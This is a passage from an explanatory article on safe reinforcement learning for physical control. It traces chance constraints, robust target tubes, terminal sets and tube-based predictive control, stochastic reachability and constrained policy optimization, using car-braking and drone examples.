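# Safe reinforcement learning for control with chance constraints, safety tubes and reachable terminal sets

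## What it means for a learning controller to be safe

Safe reinforcement learning for control studies controllers that improve by trial and error while keeping a physical system, such as a car, a robot arm or a drone, within limits that protect it and the people around it. It draws on reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that finds good behaviour from experience without needing an exact description of the system. It also draws on control theory, which starts from such a description and proves what the system will do if that description is right. In one family of methods that combines the two, the controller learns a model from data, uses it to predict a range of possible futures, and takes an action only if a dependable way of staying within the limits will still exist afterwards.

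The *state* of a system is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment. For a car approaching a wall, the state can be its distance from the wall and its speed. The *input*, which reinforcement learning researchers call the action, is whatever the controller can set, here the brake. A *policy*, or controller, is a rule that maps each state to an input. Each step earns a *reward*, a number that scores it, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Control engineers prefer to minimise a cost, which is the negative of the reward.

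At the start of training nobody knows which inputs earn a high reward, so the learner has to try some whose results it cannot predict. This is called *exploration*. The simplest schemes sometimes pick inputs at random, which does not guarantee safety, as *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) points out. In a video game that hardly matters, because the game can be restarted after a crash. Much of the standard theory assumes something like a restart. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that conventional algorithms assume a suitable policy can eventually reach any state from any other, which is false for a wrecked machine. Model-free reinforcement learning learns a policy without learning a model, and *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists its guarantees as "none intrinsic".

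### The system and what nobody knows about it

Most of the work described below writes the system as

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) + w(k)

where k counts time steps, x(k) is the state, u(k) is the input, the function f is the dynamics, and w(k) is noise such as gusts of wind or bumps in the road. In practice f is never known exactly. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, split it into two parts, f = h + g. The part h is a prior model, perhaps from textbook physics, and g is the *model error*, which the controller has to learn.

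Model error and noise both make the next state uncertain. The error g is a fixed function of the state and input, so measurements can reveal it. The noise takes a new value at each step, so measurements can reveal its distribution but don't help predict its next value. Machine learning researchers call the reducible uncertainty epistemic and the irreducible uncertainty aleatoric. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) stresses that the distinction depends on the model. For example, if a car's model has no variable for the road surface, changes in grip look like noise. If the car gets a sensor that distinguishes wet asphalt from dry, much of that noise becomes model error, which data can reduce.

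### Why obeying a constraint now is not enough

The *constraint set* X contains the allowed states and inputs. For the car, the distance to the wall must not fall below zero, and the braking cannot exceed what the tyres can deliver. A car with speed v and maximum deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) with a maximum deceleration of 6 m/s², that is 400/12, or about 33 m.

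A car travelling at that speed 20 m from the wall has not yet violated any constraint. But even if it brakes immediately, it will hit the wall 1.2 seconds later at about 45 km/h, so no policy can prevent the violation.

Planning a few steps ahead does not solve this problem. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, ran the braking task with a controller that planned five steps ahead and replanned at every step. The early plans looked safe because they ended short of the wall. By the fourth step the controller was braking as hard as it could, but a crash was already unavoidable. Longer plans prevented a crash from more starting states, but the controller needs a description of the states from which it can still avoid one.

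That description is the *safe set*, the states from which some policy can keep the constraints satisfied from then on. For the car, it contains every combination of distance d and speed v with d ≥ v²/12. Names vary between papers. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021) calls the largest such set the viability kernel. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) uses "safe set" for what most control engineers would call the constraint set.

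The safe set depends on the dynamics, so model error affects safety as well as performance. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s² of braking, the same car needs 50 m to stop. A controller whose model still uses 6 m/s² will classify a car 40 m from the wall as safe, even though it cannot stop in time.

An *invariant set* is a set of states that the system, once inside, never leaves under a particular controller. If the controller brakes fully until the car stops, the spare distance d − v²/12 stays constant, so the set d ≥ v²/12 is invariant. The set of states in which the car is already parked in front of the wall is also invariant. It is far smaller, but confirming that it is invariant requires almost no knowledge of the tyres. Once the state enters an invariant set that lies inside the constraint set, the system satisfies the constraints for as long as it uses that controller.

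A controller that does this job is called a *backup controller*. It may make no progress toward the goal. In the driving example of Koller and colleagues, it is a simple rule that keeps the car in a small region around the centre of its lane. Learned policies also have invariant sets, which usually start small. Yang and colleagues describe how the region in which a policy stays safe typically grows during training. A state that is safe under a backup controller can therefore be unsafe under a half-trained policy.

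The last set is the *reachable set*, which contains all the states the system could be in after a given number of steps, given the inputs and the uncertainty. Suppose the car is 45 m from the wall at 20 m/s, and its brakes are known only to deliver between 5 and 7 m/s². After one second of full braking, the car will be between 27.5 and 28.5 m from the wall, at a speed between 13 and 15 m/s. In the worst case, it needs another 22.5 m to stop and has 27.5 m. Every state in the reachable set is safe, so the action is safe, even though we don't know which state will occur. If the car coasts for that second instead, it will be 25 m from the wall and still moving at 20 m/s, which is too close to stop even if the brakes deliver 7 m/s².

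### Three meanings of "safe"

Researchers have attached the word to requirements of quite different strength. The most common in reinforcement learning is a limit on expected total cost. Each step incurs a cost c for unsafe behaviour, for instance 1 if the state violates a constraint and 0 otherwise, and the policy has to satisfy

E[ Σ γᵏ c(x(k), u(k)) ] ≤ d

where E is the average over runs, γ is a discount factor of at most 1, and d is the budget. Its popularity has a practical reason. The cost has the same mathematical form as the reward, so a training algorithm can subtract a multiple of one from the other and carry on much as before.

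Such a limit constrains only the average, so, as *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) objects, any particular state may be unsafe. If one start in a hundred puts the car in a difficult position, a policy can crash from every one of those and still meet a budget of 0.01 crashes per run. However, Wachi and colleagues show that the probability of at least one violation in a run is never greater than the expected number of violating steps. An undiscounted budget of 0.01 violating steps therefore caps the chance of any violation at 1%. Koller and colleagues' stronger claim, that violations can be arbitrarily large and frequent, is thus too harsh where the budget is small. With a budget of several violating steps per run, the inequality gives no useful bound.

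Experiments suggest that the worry is justified. Hao and colleagues trained four standard expected-cost methods on emergency braking and tested each from the same 15 starting states. Three violated the physical stopping condition from at least one start. The fourth never did, but its driving cost averaged 39% above the optimum. Their own method, which learns a measure of whether a violation lies ahead, was safe from all 15 starts, with a driving cost about 1% above the optimum. The task's safe boundary can be written in one line of algebra, so the task's difficulty is unlikely to explain the failures.

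A *chance constraint* requires that a constraint hold with at least a stated probability:

Pr( c(x(k), u(k)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ p

Here c is a constraint function that is negative or zero when the constraint is satisfied, such as minus the distance to the wall. The formula limits how often violations may occur, but not how severe they are.

The strictest of the three is satisfaction under every disturbance in a bounded set W, which control engineers call robust constraint satisfaction:

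x(k) ∈ X for all k, for every sequence of disturbances with w(k) ∈ W

In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) rank these requirements by level. Hard constraints are at the top, chance constraints are in the middle, and the bottom level includes expected-cost limits and other methods that only encourage safety. They add that real systems often mix levels. For example, a motor's torque limit is hard, while a preferred distance from an obstacle may be soft.

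Stricter safety levels require the car to leave more room to stop. If its brakes deliver between 5 and 7 m/s², the robust requirement assumes 5 m/s², so the car needs 40 m at 20 m/s. If the deceleration instead follows a bell curve with a mean of 6 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², the car needs about 39 m for a 95% chance of stopping in time and about 45 m for 99.9%. No distance guarantees that it will stop in time, because the bell curve has no lower limit. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues, 2025) similarly notes that planning for the worst case can make a controller overly cautious and that assuming bounded noise can itself be restrictive, while chance constraints can handle unbounded noise.

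### Safe at each step, or safe for the whole run

A chance constraint leaves open what the probability covers. A *per-step guarantee* bounds it separately at each time step:

Pr( x(k) ∈ X ) ≥ p for each k

A *whole-run guarantee* bounds the probability that no violation happens at any time during operation:

Pr( x(k) ∈ X for all k ) ≥ 1 − δ

The second statement differs only in having "for all k" inside the brackets, but it is much stronger. With p = 0.99, the first permits a 1% risk at every step, so the total risk over a long run can approach 100%. The second limits the risk over the entire run to δ, which is what matters to passengers. Koller and colleagues, who define safety in the second way, observe that predictive control with chance constraints, in which a controller replans over a short horizon at each step, typically provides the first kind of guarantee.

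Koller and colleagues can bound the risk over unlimited time because their system has no random noise in its dynamics. The only uncertainty is about the fixed function g, so if the learned bounds on g are right, they stay right for as long as the machine runs. Unbounded noise at every step would generally rule out such a guarantee, because each step would bring a new chance of an extreme disturbance.

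### Predicting with a margin of error

To use any of these definitions, a controller needs a measure of how wrong its model might be at each state and input. Much of the work on safe learning gets this from a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model fitted to noisy measurements of an unknown function. At any point z, it gives a mean μ(z), which is its estimate of the function, and a standard deviation σ(z), which measures how far off that estimate is likely to be. Here z is a pair of state and input, and the measurements y are the gaps between what the prior model h predicted and what the system did. The user supplies a kernel k(z, z′), which sets how similar the function's values at two points should be, usually less the further apart the points are. The predictions are then μ(z) = k(z)ᵀ(K + λ²I)⁻¹y and σ²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ(K + λ²I)⁻¹k(z), where k(z) lists the kernel values between z and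 the measured points, K holds those between the measured points, I is the identity matrix and λ is the standard deviation of the measurement noise. The subtracted term makes σ small near the data and vanishes far from it, where σ returns to its starting value, √k(z, z).

A safety proof needs, as well as a plausible σ, a factor β such that |μ(z) − g(z)| ≤ β σ(z) holds with high probability at every point the controller will rely on. Such factors exist in theory, but Scampicchio and colleagues note that they typically depend on unknown quantities, such as a measure of the true function's complexity, so engineers tend to choose β by judgement. The kernel matters just as much. Schoellig and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to measurements of uneven ground with a gap in the middle. The error band widened over the gap, as it should, when the settings were well chosen, but with the wrong settings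 the prediction was biased and overconfident.

### Data that only action can supply

More data reduces a model's error in a region only if the data is informative about that region. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a small example in which a hidden coin determines what happens in region B but has no effect on region A. No number of measurements in A reduces the uncertainty about B, but a single measurement in B removes it.

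For a physical machine, region B may be the dangerous part. Data from a car that has only braked gently provide little evidence about how its tyres behave at the limit of their grip, which affects its stopping distance in an emergency. A learner with no model can find the boundary by crossing it. Massiani and colleagues tested such a learner on a simulated hovering craft with a single state variable. After 20 episodes and 196 measurements, its policy was safe from nearly every state that could be safe, but it had failed four times, the last time in episode 15. Outside simulation, each failure might have destroyed a drone.

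The usual way around this is to start in a region where a backup controller is known to work, gather data there, and use the kernel's smoothness assumption to extrapolate slightly beyond it. How far this extrapolation can go depends on the system. If the system's behaviour changes abruptly, or if no sequence of cautious steps can reach the states of interest, the controller can only confirm that an action is safe by taking it.

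## 1959 to 2010: chance constraints, tubes and terminal sets in control theory

Safe learning uses older tools to bound risk, enclose future states and end every plan somewhere safe. Their inventors assumed that the designer knew the dynamics and could describe the noise. In their 2026 overview, Schoellig and colleagues still list chance-constrained planning, constraint tightening and invariant terminal sets among the usual ways to control a machine with a learned model.

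### Turning a probability into a margin

The chance constraint comes from operations research. In *Chance-Constrained Programming*, Charnes and Cooper (1959) studied planning over time when some quantities are random, and illustrated their method with an industrial example. They looked for decision rules, which fix in advance how each decision will depend on what has happened by then. Later authors also credit a paper the two wrote with Gifford Symonds.

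In a follow-up, Charnes and Cooper (1963), in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, showed that under certain conditions a planner can replace such a problem with one that has no random elements. Control engineers mostly use the Gaussian case, which takes three lines to derive. Suppose the predicted state x has a bell-curve distribution with mean z and covariance Σ, a matrix that holds the variance of each component and how the components vary together. The constraint is aᵀx ≤ b, where the vector a and the number b describe a flat boundary such as a wall. Then aᵀx also follows a bell curve, with mean aᵀz and variance aᵀΣa, so

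Pr( aᵀx ≤ b ) = Φ( (b − aᵀz) / √(aᵀΣa) )

where Φ(s) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below s. The chance constraint requires this to be at least p. Since Φ is increasing, applying its inverse to both sides and rearranging gives

aᵀz ≤ b − Φ⁻¹(p)·√(aᵀΣa)

This is an ordinary limit on the planned state z, moved inward by a margin. Control engineers call this *constraint tightening*. The factor Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.64 for 95%, 2.33 for 99% and 3.09 for 99.9%. If a car's stopping point has a standard deviation of half a metre, the car must plan to stop 0.82 m, 1.16 m or 1.55 m short of the wall at these three probabilities.

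The margin is correct only if Σ is correct. If the standard deviation is actually one metre, the car with a margin set for a 1% risk will hit the wall about one time in eight.

The formula also covers only one constraint at a time. In 1965 *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* addressed the harder case where several constraints must hold together with a stated probability. A planner can handle this case cautiously by dividing the permitted risk among the constraints, because the chance that at least one fails is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. To keep the total risk over 20 steps below 5%, it can allow 0.25% at each step, which raises the margin from 1.64 to 2.81 standard deviations.

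In 1981, *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* compared chance-constrained programming with a rival method, stochastic programming with recourse, in which the planner can correct a decision after seeing the outcome but incurs a penalty for doing so. It concluded that chance-constrained programming was "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". The criticism is fair for a physical machine, because a chance constraint doesn't account for how severe a violation is or specify what the controller should do after one.

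### Target tubes and the worst case

Engineers often cannot assign a reliable probability to a disturbance but know roughly how large it can get. In *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) assumed such limits and required success under every disturbance within them. Their motivating problems included keeping a chemical process out of a critical region and bringing a spacecraft back through the atmosphere.

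A *target tube* is a sequence of allowed regions X(1), …, X(N), one for each time step. The designer writes it down as a requirement. (The tubes in predictive control, described below, are instead predictions of where the state can go.) Bertsekas and Rhodes treated the problem as a game. At each step the controller chooses an input, knowing the state, and then an opponent they called Nature chooses the disturbance, knowing the input. They solved the game backwards from the last step, starting with X\*(N) = X(N):

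E(k+1) = { z : z + w ∈ X\*(k+1) for every w ∈ W }

T(k) = { x : f(x, u) ∈ E(k+1) for some allowed u }

X\*(k) = T(k) ∩ X(k)

The set E(k+1) is the region for step k+1 with a margin removed. If an input would bring the state into E(k+1) without a disturbance, the state still lands in the full region under any possible disturbance. T(k) contains the states from which some allowed input can do this. The intersection then removes any state that violates the constraint at step k.

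A controller with perfect state measurements can keep the state inside the target tube for all N steps if and only if the state starts in T(0). From any other start, disturbances can force the state out, whatever the controller does. For noisy sensors, Bertsekas and Rhodes could give only sufficient conditions for staying in the tube.

A one-dimensional system shows how the recursion behaves. Let x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + w(k), with |x| ≤ 1 and |u| ≤ 0.5, which could describe a drone drifting sideways in a corridor. If gusts satisfy |w| ≤ 0.1, the controller must keep |x + u| ≤ 0.9. It can do that from anywhere with |x| ≤ 1.4, so every allowed state is safe for any number of steps. If gusts can reach 0.6, which is more than the largest input, the controller can guarantee safety for one step only from |x| ≤ 0.9, for two steps from |x| ≤ 0.8 and for five from |x| ≤ 0.5. It cannot guarantee safety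 for six steps from any state.

A computer also has to store these sets. With linear dynamics, convex sets stay convex, and sets with flat faces keep flat faces, so a finite list of faces describes them exactly. For other shapes, Bertsekas and Rhodes used ellipsoids, which take few numbers to store and lead to linear control laws. The guarantee holds only if the ellipsoid fits inside the true set, so this method excludes some safe states.

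Bertsekas (1972), in *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*, then fixed a single region X and let the number of steps go to infinity. He proved that a controller can keep the state in X forever, from at least one starting state, exactly when X contains a nonempty set that the recursion leaves unchanged. The largest such set is the worst-case safe set. He also proved that if a time-varying controller can keep the state in X forever, so can one with a fixed rule, and the safe set is invariant under that rule.

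The recursion for computing the safe set can converge to a set that is too large. Bertsekas gave a scalar example in which the limit contains states from which a controller can keep the system within its constraints for any number of steps fixed in advance, but not forever. He showed that this cannot happen for continuous dynamics with an additive disturbance when the sets of allowed states and inputs are closed and bounded. With finitely many states and inputs, the recursion reaches the safe set after a finite number of steps. From 1999 on, later work obtained worst-case safe sets for nonlinear systems from value functions.

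### Predictive control and where its plans must end

Computing safe inputs for every state in advance is expensive. In the late 1970s engineers in the process industries began to use a method that plans only from the state the system is actually in. *Model predictive control* repeats the same four operations at every time step:

1. Measure the current state x(k).
2. Find the inputs v(0), …, v(N−1) with the lowest predicted cost over a horizon of N steps. The predicted states start at z(0) = x(k) and follow the model, z(i+1) = f(z(i), v(i)). All states and inputs in the plan must satisfy the constraints.
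3. Apply v(0), the first input only.
4. Discard the rest of the plan and return to the measurement.

Replanning corrects for errors in the model's predictions. But a plan that satisfies the constraints for N steps can still lead to a state from which a later violation is unavoidable, as it did in the braking test by Yang and colleagues.

The remedy is to require every plan to end in a terminal set X_f, written z(N) ∈ X_f. This set must lie inside the constraint set, and a backup controller κ must be able to keep the state in X_f using only allowed inputs. Researchers were already using such sets in the 1990s, and *Constrained model predictive control* (Mayne, Rawlings and colleagues, 2000) reviewed the theory and became its standard reference.

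With a terminal set, one can prove recursive feasibility, meaning that if a safe plan exists now, one will exist at the next step. Assume for the moment that the model is exact and that there is no noise. At step k the controller has a plan with inputs v(0), …, v(N−1) and states z(0), …, z(N), and the last state lies in X_f. It applies v(0), which takes the system to z(1). Now delete v(0) from the plan and append the backup controller's input at the end:

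v(1), v(2), …, v(N−1), κ(z(N))

The states of this new plan are z(1), …, z(N), followed by f(z(N), κ(z(N))). The old plan satisfied the constraints up to z(N−1) and v(N−1). The state z(N) is in X_f and therefore in the constraint set. The appended input is allowed, because κ gives only allowed inputs for states in X_f, and it leads to another state in X_f. So the new plan is safe, and the same argument applies at every later step.

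One safe plan at the start therefore guarantees safety for unlimited time, although each plan covers only N steps. The controller needs the shifted plan only when the optimiser finds nothing better or runs out of time. The proof doesn't depend on the objective, so the objective can change at every step without affecting safety. From 2018 on, researchers used this freedom to vet the actions of learning algorithms.

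A larger terminal set allows shorter plans. For the car, the set could be just the states in which the car is parked in front of the wall. At 20 m/s, with brakes that deliver 6 m/s², every plan must then cover the 3.3 seconds the car needs to stop. If the terminal set is instead every state with d ≥ v²/12, a one-step plan is enough, but the designer has to know the brakes well enough to prove in advance that this set is invariant.

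### A tube around the plan

With noise, the next state is no longer z(1), so the proof fails. If a plan runs along a constraint, a small disturbance can put the system in a state from which no safe plan exists.

Planning a full feedback policy, which gives an input for every possible state, would solve this, but Raković and Mayne (2005) call it "usually prohibitively difficult" in *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control*. Planning a fixed sequence of inputs is easy, but the uncertainty accumulates. In the one-dimensional system with |w| ≤ 0.1, the possible deviation from the plan grows by 0.1 per step, and after ten steps it takes up all the room the constraints allow.

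Their controller is a compromise, one of several that Mayne and his colleagues developed in the early 2000s. It plans one trajectory without noise and uses a simple feedback rule, fixed in advance, to hold the real state near it. Take linear dynamics, x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + w(k), where A and B are known matrices. The planned state z follows z(k+1) = Az(k) + Bv(k), and the input to the real system is

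u(k) = v(k) + K(x(k) − z(k))

where the matrix K sets how strongly the controller corrects a deviation. (Raković and Mayne allow a more general correction than a fixed matrix, which can make the tube narrower.) Write e = x − z for the error. Subtracting the planned dynamics from the real ones gives

e(k+1) = (A + BK)e(k) + w(k)

The planned input v cancels out, so the error obeys the same equation whatever the controller plans. The designer can therefore compute limits on the error once, before the machine runs. This requires a set R such that (A + BK)e + w is in R for every e in R and every w in W. If the error starts in R, it stays there, so the real state is always in the set z(k) + R. The sequence of these sets is the *tube*.

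Each planned state z and input v must now leave room for the tube, so that z + e and v + Ke satisfy the constraints for every e in R.

In the one-dimensional system with A = B = 1 and K = −0.5, the error follows e(k+1) = 0.5e(k) + w(k). If |w| ≤ 0.1, a tube of radius r must satisfy 0.5r + 0.1 ≤ r, so the smallest radius is 0.2. The constraint |x| ≤ 1 then tightens to |z| ≤ 0.8. The feedback can use up to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of the input, so |u| ≤ 0.5 tightens to |v| ≤ 0.4.

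Suppose the real state is 0.9, which is allowed for x but not for z. The planner can start its trajectory at z = 0.7, because the error of 0.2 is just inside the tube. If it plans v = −0.4, the feedback adds −0.5 × 0.2 = −0.1, and the total input is −0.5, exactly at the limit. The planned state moves to 0.3 and the real state to between 0.3 and 0.5, so the error is between 0 and 0.2, which keeps the real state in the tube.

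*Robust model predictive control of constrained linear systems with bounded disturbances* (2005), by Mayne, Seron and Raković, repaired the proof by letting the optimiser choose the plan's initial state, which can differ from the measured one. At the next step the real state is somewhere in z(1) + R, so the optimiser can choose z(1) as its new starting point. The rest of the old plan is still valid from there because the planned trajectory contains no noise. The backup controller's input extends the plan by one step as before, provided that the terminal set is invariant and satisfies the tightened constraints.

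Raković and Mayne tried their version on a simulated system with two state variables, a horizon of 21 steps and disturbances of up to 0.5 in each variable. Finding the plan took only slightly more computation than ordinary predictive control. They also proved that the state converges exponentially to the set R around the target. It can't converge to the target itself because each new disturbance pushes it away.

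For Gaussian noise, no finite tube contains the error with certainty, but a tube can contain it with a stated probability at each step. Let w have a standard deviation of 0.05. With K = −0.5, the variance s² of the error settles where s² = 0.25s² + 0.0025, which gives s ≈ 0.058. A Gaussian has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean, so the 95% radius is about 0.113. The feedback is half the size of the error, so its 95% bound is about 0.057. The table also shows a stronger correction, K = −1, which cancels all of the previous error.

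| Noise | K | Tube radius | Limit on planned state | Limit on planned input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at most 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| at most 0.1 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Gaussian, s.d. 0.05 | −0.5 | 0.113 | 0.887 | 0.443 |
| Gaussian, s.d. 0.05 | −1 | 0.098 | 0.902 | 0.402 |

Under bounded noise, K = −1 is better here because it halves the tube's width and needs no more of the input. Under Gaussian noise there is a trade-off, because the narrower tube leaves less input for the planner.

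With K = −0.5, the Gaussian tube is little more than half as wide as the worst-case tube, even though about 5% of the Gaussian gusts are larger than 0.1. The worst-case tube is wider because it must contain the error after a long series of maximal gusts in the same direction, which is very unlikely if the gusts are independent. But real gusts are often correlated, and a steady wind of 0.1 pushes the error to 0.2, well outside the 95% tube.

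The 95% is also a per-step guarantee. If the plan stays at 0.887 for 100 steps, the real state will exceed 1 in two or three of them on average. When the error leaves the tube, the repaired proof no longer applies, because z(1) is not a permitted starting point for the new plan. The controller can then continue along the old planned trajectory and let the feedback bring the state back. But a large enough error requires more input than the motor can deliver, and then the error equation no longer holds.

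### The greatest probability of staying safe

A tube built around one fixed feedback rule shows that a certain level of safety is achievable, but not how much safer the best possible controller would be. In 2006, Amin, Abate and colleagues posed that question as an optimal control problem in *Reachability Analysis for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*. Abate, Prandini and colleagues gave a full solution in 2008 in *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*. A hybrid system combines continuous variables, such as temperatures, with discrete ones, such as which heater is on.

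They start from a simple observation. For a target tube T(0), …, T(N), let 1_T(k)(x) equal 1 if x is in T(k) and 0 otherwise. The product of these numbers along a run is 1 if the state never leaves the target tube and 0 if it leaves even once. The average of the product over all runs is therefore the probability of staying inside throughout. To maximise it, the designer works backwards from the last step:

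V_N(x) = 1_T(N)(x)

V_k(x) = 1_T(k)(x) · max over u of E[ V_{k+1}(f(x, u) + w) ]

Solving a problem in stages from the end like this is called dynamic programming. V_0(x) is the greatest probability, over all controllers, of staying in the target tube from x, and the inputs that attain the maximum at each stage form a controller that achieves it. The recursion has the same structure as that of Bertsekas and Rhodes, but it averages over disturbances instead of requiring that every disturbance be harmless. It gives a whole-run guarantee over N steps.

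Vinod and Oishi (2018), in *Stochastic Reachability of a Target Tube*, illustrate the recursion with the same one-dimensional system, now with |u| ≤ 0.1 and Gaussian noise of variance 0.001. The allowed region at step k is |x| ≤ 0.6ᵏ, so the bound shrinks from 1 to about 0.078 over five steps. In the last step, if |x(4)| ≤ 0.1, the controller can aim at zero, and the state ends within 0.078 of zero with probability 98.6%. At the edge of the region for step 4, where x = 0.13, the controller can aim no closer to zero than 0.03, and the probability falls to about 94%. The recursion then averages these probabilities to score the states at step 3, and so on back to the start.

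Abate and colleagues applied the method to heating two rooms. Only one heater could be on at a time, and both rooms had to stay between 17.5 and 22 °C for ten hours, in 60 steps of ten minutes, with 6 °C outside. A command to switch heaters worked with probability 0.8, had no effect with probability 0.1, and put the system in the wrong mode with probability 0.1. They mapped the starting temperatures from which the best controller would succeed with probabilities from 50% to 97%. The 97% region was the smallest and lay away from the temperature limits. The best switching rule hardly changed until the last few steps, so a fixed rule would have been almost as safe.

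Summers and Lygeros (2010), in *Verification of discrete time stochastic hybrid systems*, extended the method to tasks where the system must reach a target and avoid danger. They treated two versions, with examples from fisheries management and finance. If the system must be in the target at the final step, the task is to stay in a target tube whose last region is the target. If it may arrive at any time, the recursion sets V_k(x) to 1 whenever x is in the target, since the task is then complete.

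In practice the recursion runs on a grid of states, which limits it to small systems. Vinod and Oishi's one-dimensional example used 201 grid points. At the same resolution, a system with two state variables needs about 40,000. A drone described by three position and three velocity coordinates needs about 66 trillion, and storing one number for each would take more than 500 terabytes per time step. The computer also has to search over inputs and average over disturbances at every grid point. The computation and memory required grow exponentially with the number of state variables, which control engineers call the curse of dimensionality.

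### What convexity made computable

Vinod and Oishi avoided the grid for linear systems. They assume that the allowed inputs form a convex, closed and bounded set, that the regions of the target tube are convex and closed, and that the noise has a *log-concave* density, one whose logarithm never curves upward. Gaussian, uniform and exponential noise all meet this last condition. They proved that under these assumptions V_k is log-concave at every step, so the states with V_0(x) ≥ α form a convex set for any probability α.

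The proof is by backward induction. The function 1_T(N) is log-concave because T(N) is convex. Averaging over log-concave noise preserves log-concavity when the dynamics are linear. Maximising over a convex set of inputs and multiplying by 1_T(k) also preserve it, so if V_{k+1} is log-concave, then V_k is too.

If a set is convex, every point on a line between two of its members also belongs to it, so a few points on its boundary can certify a whole region. Vinod and Oishi's algorithm first finds one state from which the system can stay in the target tube with probability at least α. It then searches outward from that state, along each of a list of directions, for the last state where this still holds. The polytope with these states as corners lies entirely inside the true set. Memory use grows in proportion to the number of directions, and the searches can run in parallel. Stopping early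 gives a smaller but still valid region. In a system with many state variables, though, a short list of directions may miss much of the true set.

Once two such sets are available, finding others takes almost no extra computation. For example, averaging any state from the 80% set with any state from the 95% set, using weights of 0.31 and 0.69 respectively, gives a state that is safe with probability 90%.

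The algorithm gains this speed by considering only input sequences fixed at the start. A controller that reacts to the state can do at least as well and sometimes far better. In the earlier one-dimensional system, suppose that |x| ≤ 1, |u| ≤ 0.5, the noise has standard deviation 0.05 and the state starts at zero. With a fixed input sequence, the standard deviation of the state reaches 0.5 after 100 steps, so the chance of leaving the allowed region is at least 4.6%. A controller that cancels each disturbance at the next step has practically no chance of leaving it. A safe controller may therefore exist even when the algorithm returns an empty set.

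The final obstacle is computing the probability that all the constraints hold at every step. No closed formula exists for it, even with fixed inputs, so the algorithm needs a further approximation, such as dividing the risk among the constraints. The recursion still applies to nonlinear dynamics, but the sets may not be convex, so a polytope whose vertices are safe states may contain unsafe ones.

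## 1999 to 2018: the first attempts to keep a learning agent within limits

Target tubes, terminal sets and maximal safety probabilities all require a model of the dynamics. Many reinforcement learning researchers worked without one and limited the agent's average behaviour instead. Control engineers who wanted a controller to learn kept a model, bounded its error, and later began to estimate that bound from data.

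### Limits on average cost

The expected-cost limit has a standard mathematical form, the *constrained Markov decision process*, whose theory Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book of that name. In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state and input, possibly with some randomness. The constrained version can have several costs, each with its own limit, and the task is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those that meet every limit. If there are finitely many states and the transition probabilities are known, linear programming solves the problem. The unknowns are how often the policy uses each input in each state, and the expected reward and costs are linear in these frequencies.

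Such a limit permits rare disasters. Suppose a robot arm hands parts to a worker, and the cost of a run is the force, in newtons, by which the hardest contact exceeds a safe level. The limit is an average of 1 N per run. A slow policy exceeds the safe level by 1 N in every run. A fast policy stays within the safe level in 999 runs out of 1,000 and exceeds it by 1,000 N in the other. Both average 1 N, so both meet the limit, and training will favour the fast policy if it earns more reward.

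Discounting weakens the limit further. Suppose a crash counts as 1 and nothing else counts. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a crash at step 500 adds only 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066, to the total, so a policy that crashes at step 500 of every run meets a budget of 0.01.

Linear programming is impractical for a walking robot with dozens of continuous state variables. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) trained neural-network policies under such limits by updating the policies in small steps. The algorithm runs the current policy, estimates how changes to it would affect reward and cost, and picks the change with the largest predicted gain in reward among those that keep the predicted cost within the limit. Because the estimates come from states that the old policy visited, the algorithm also limits the average divergence between the old and new policies to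 δ. If no step this small can satisfy the cost limit, the algorithm ignores the reward and takes a step that reduces the cost.

Achiam and colleagues proved that, before further approximations, each new policy satisfies

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γε / (1 − γ)²

where J_C is the expected total cost, d is its limit, and ε is the largest expected change in future cost, over all states, from choosing one action by the new policy instead of the old. The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, it allows the cost to exceed the limit by 140, but an agent that pays a cost of 1 at every step forever accumulates only 100.

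In simulation the algorithm did much better than the bound. The tests used a point mass, a four-legged robot and a humanoid with 102 state variables. In one task the robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay in a region narrower than the circle. The algorithm kept the cost near its limit for most of training. A rival algorithm that adjusted its penalty on cost during training went well over the limit when the four-legged robot learned to run, because the penalty rose too slowly. With a fixed penalty, the same robot ran up huge costs at a weight of 1 and never learned to earn any reward at a weight of 5. The boundaries in the circle task existed only as a cost, so the robots could cross them unharmed and go on learning. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) later matched or improved on these results by projecting each update back onto the set of policies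 that meet the limit.

Expected-cost limits remain the right choice when harm adds up, as with energy use or gearbox wear. They also suit training in simulation, where crashes do no damage, especially for robots with too many state variables for a safety proof. Schoellig and colleagues class them as "soft constraints".

### Being able to go back

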